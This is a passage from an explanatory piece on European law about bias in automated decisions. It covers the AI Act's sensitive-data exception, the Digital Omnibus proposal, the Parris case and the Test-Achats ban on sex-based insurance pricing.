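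The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, makes a narrow exception for developers of high-risk systems, which include hiring and credit-scoring tools. They may process sensitive data when it is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, but they must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, would not work. They must also restrict access, keep the data from third parties, record why they needed it, and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

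In November 2025 the European Commission proposed widening this exception as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The draft covered systems that aren't high-risk, and companies that use a system as well as those that build it. It also replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary". The wider version would matter to the warehouse, which is a user, because its applicants may differ from the people on whom the developer tested the formulas. But the exception permits the repair without requiring it, and deleting the data afterwards makes the work harder for an outsider to check.

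A European court has also rejected a claim of combined discrimination, as the court did in *DeGraffenreid*. David Parris, an Irish lecturer, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension, but the scheme required couples to have married or registered a civil partnership before the member turned 60. Ireland did not recognize civil partnerships until Parris was 64. In 2016 the EU's Court of Justice found no discrimination by age or by sexual orientation taken separately, and held that combining the two could not create a new category of discrimination. A 2023 EU directive does recognize intersectional discrimination, but only in pay.

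### The EU's ban on sex-based insurance prices

European law has been much stricter than American law about explicit routing in insurance. A 2004 EU directive required insurers to charge women and men the same, but let countries make exceptions where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. Belgium used the exception for life insurance, and the consumer group Test-Achats challenged it. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck the exception down, effective December 21, 2012. The court objected that countries could keep the exception indefinitely, which would defeat the directive's purpose of equal treatment.

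The insurers' tables were the same kind of evidence that Los Angeles had offered in *Manhart*, and that evidence failed in both places. But the American ruling applies only to employers. A US company that arranges pensions for its staff must ignore sex, while in most states an insurer selling life insurance directly to the same workers can use separate tables for women and men. Some states forbid sex-based prices for car insurance, and federal law forbids them for most individual health plans.

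The European ban stopped insurers from openly routing customers by sex, but insurers still wanted to predict risk. The Commission's guidelines after the ruling let them keep using inputs that affect risk in their own right, even if those inputs are correlated with sex. A car insurer may charge more for a powerful engine, even though men drive more of these cars, but it may not set prices by the driver's height or weight, because that would be a way of guessing sex. A regulator can apply that distinction much more easily to a price list with ten entries than to a neural network that combines hundreds of inputs, each of which arguably affects risk in its own right.
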